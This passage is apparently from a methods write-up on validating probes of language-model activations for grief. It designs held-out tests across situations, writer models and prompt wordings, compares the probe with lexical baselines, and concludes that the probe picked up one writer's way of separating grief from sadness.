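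Such habits are a serious concern for emotion stories, since one language model often writes the whole set. Suppose the common signal has a squared length of 20, as before, and some of it comes from the writer's habit of setting grief stories in the evening. A second writer conveys the emotions in the same way but lacks this habit. With 16 training situations, the model of a story's activation gives these accuracies on unseen situations:

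| Source of the common signal | First writer's stories | Second writer's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 99% | 99% |
| Half emotion, half habit | 99% | 88% |
| Habit only | 99% | 50% |

The holdout by situation gives the same result in all three cases, and only testing on the second writer's stories shows whether the probe uses the habit. In the middle row, the probe weights the habit and the emotion equally, but those stories contain only half the signal it learned to use.

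Two language models may write in similar ways, because they were trained on much of the same text and one may have been trained on the other's output. Stories written by people would be a stricter test, though they are more expensive and usually differ in other ways.

### A design for grief and fear

The constructed example can combine these checks by adding sadness and neutral stories to the grief and fear stories about the same 20 situations. In a neutral story about the missed train, a man checks the timetable and reads until the next train comes. With five stories for each combination of situation and class, there are 400 stories in total.

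1. Have the first writer produce the 400 stories, and a second writer another 400 from the same prompts. Then ask the first writer for 80 more, one per combination, using a differently worded prompt.
2. Assign whole situations to five folds. All stories about a situation go into the same fold, whoever wrote them.
3. In each round, train a probe to separate grief from the other three classes, using only the first writer's original stories about 16 situations.
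4. Score the probe on all three sets of stories about the other four situations. Calculate separate AUCs for grief against fear, grief against sadness and grief against neutral.
5. Train the lexical baselines (word counts and averaged word vectors) and a classifier for length and layout on the same training stories, and score them on the same test stories.
6. Train another probe on the second writer's stories about the 16 situations, and score it on that writer's stories about the other four. If it does badly too, those stories may simply be harder.

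Both the writer and the situations are new to the probe from step 3 when it labels the second writer's stories, but only the situations are new to the probe in step 6.

| Possible explanation of a high score | Result that would count against it | Doubt that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Plots tied to particular situations | The AUCs stay high on held-out situations | Two situations may still be nearly identical |
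| General unpleasantness | Grief scores well above both fear and sadness | The grief stories may be the most unpleasant, which readers would have to rate |
| Length or layout | The classifier for length and layout stays near 0.5 | It may lack a relevant feature |
| Vocabulary | The lexical baselines do much worse than the probe | The baselines ignore context and most word order |
| The first writer's habits | The AUCs hold on the second writer's stories | The two writers may share habits |
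| The wording of the prompt | The AUCs hold for the reworded prompt | One rewording is a small sample |
| Grief itself | Grief and sadness get similar scores | The writers may not have made them different enough |

Suppose the probe reaches an AUC of 0.99 against neutral, 0.98 against fear and 0.80 against sadness on the first writer's stories, while averaged word vectors reach 0.97, 0.94 and 0.76. The comparison with sadness is the most informative, because word vectors already score close to 1 in the other two. The probe leads by only 0.04 against sadness, and with 20 situations each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, even if stories within a situation are independent. That lead is too small to conclude that the activations add anything to the words.

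On the second writer's stories, the probe reaches 0.97 against neutral and 0.95 against fear, but only 0.58 against sadness. A probe trained on that writer's stories reaches 0.79 against sadness, so the stories contain a usable difference. The original probe therefore seems to have learned how the first writer distinguishes grief from sadness. It can detect sorrow in new situations and in another writer's stories, but these results do not justify calling it a grief probe.
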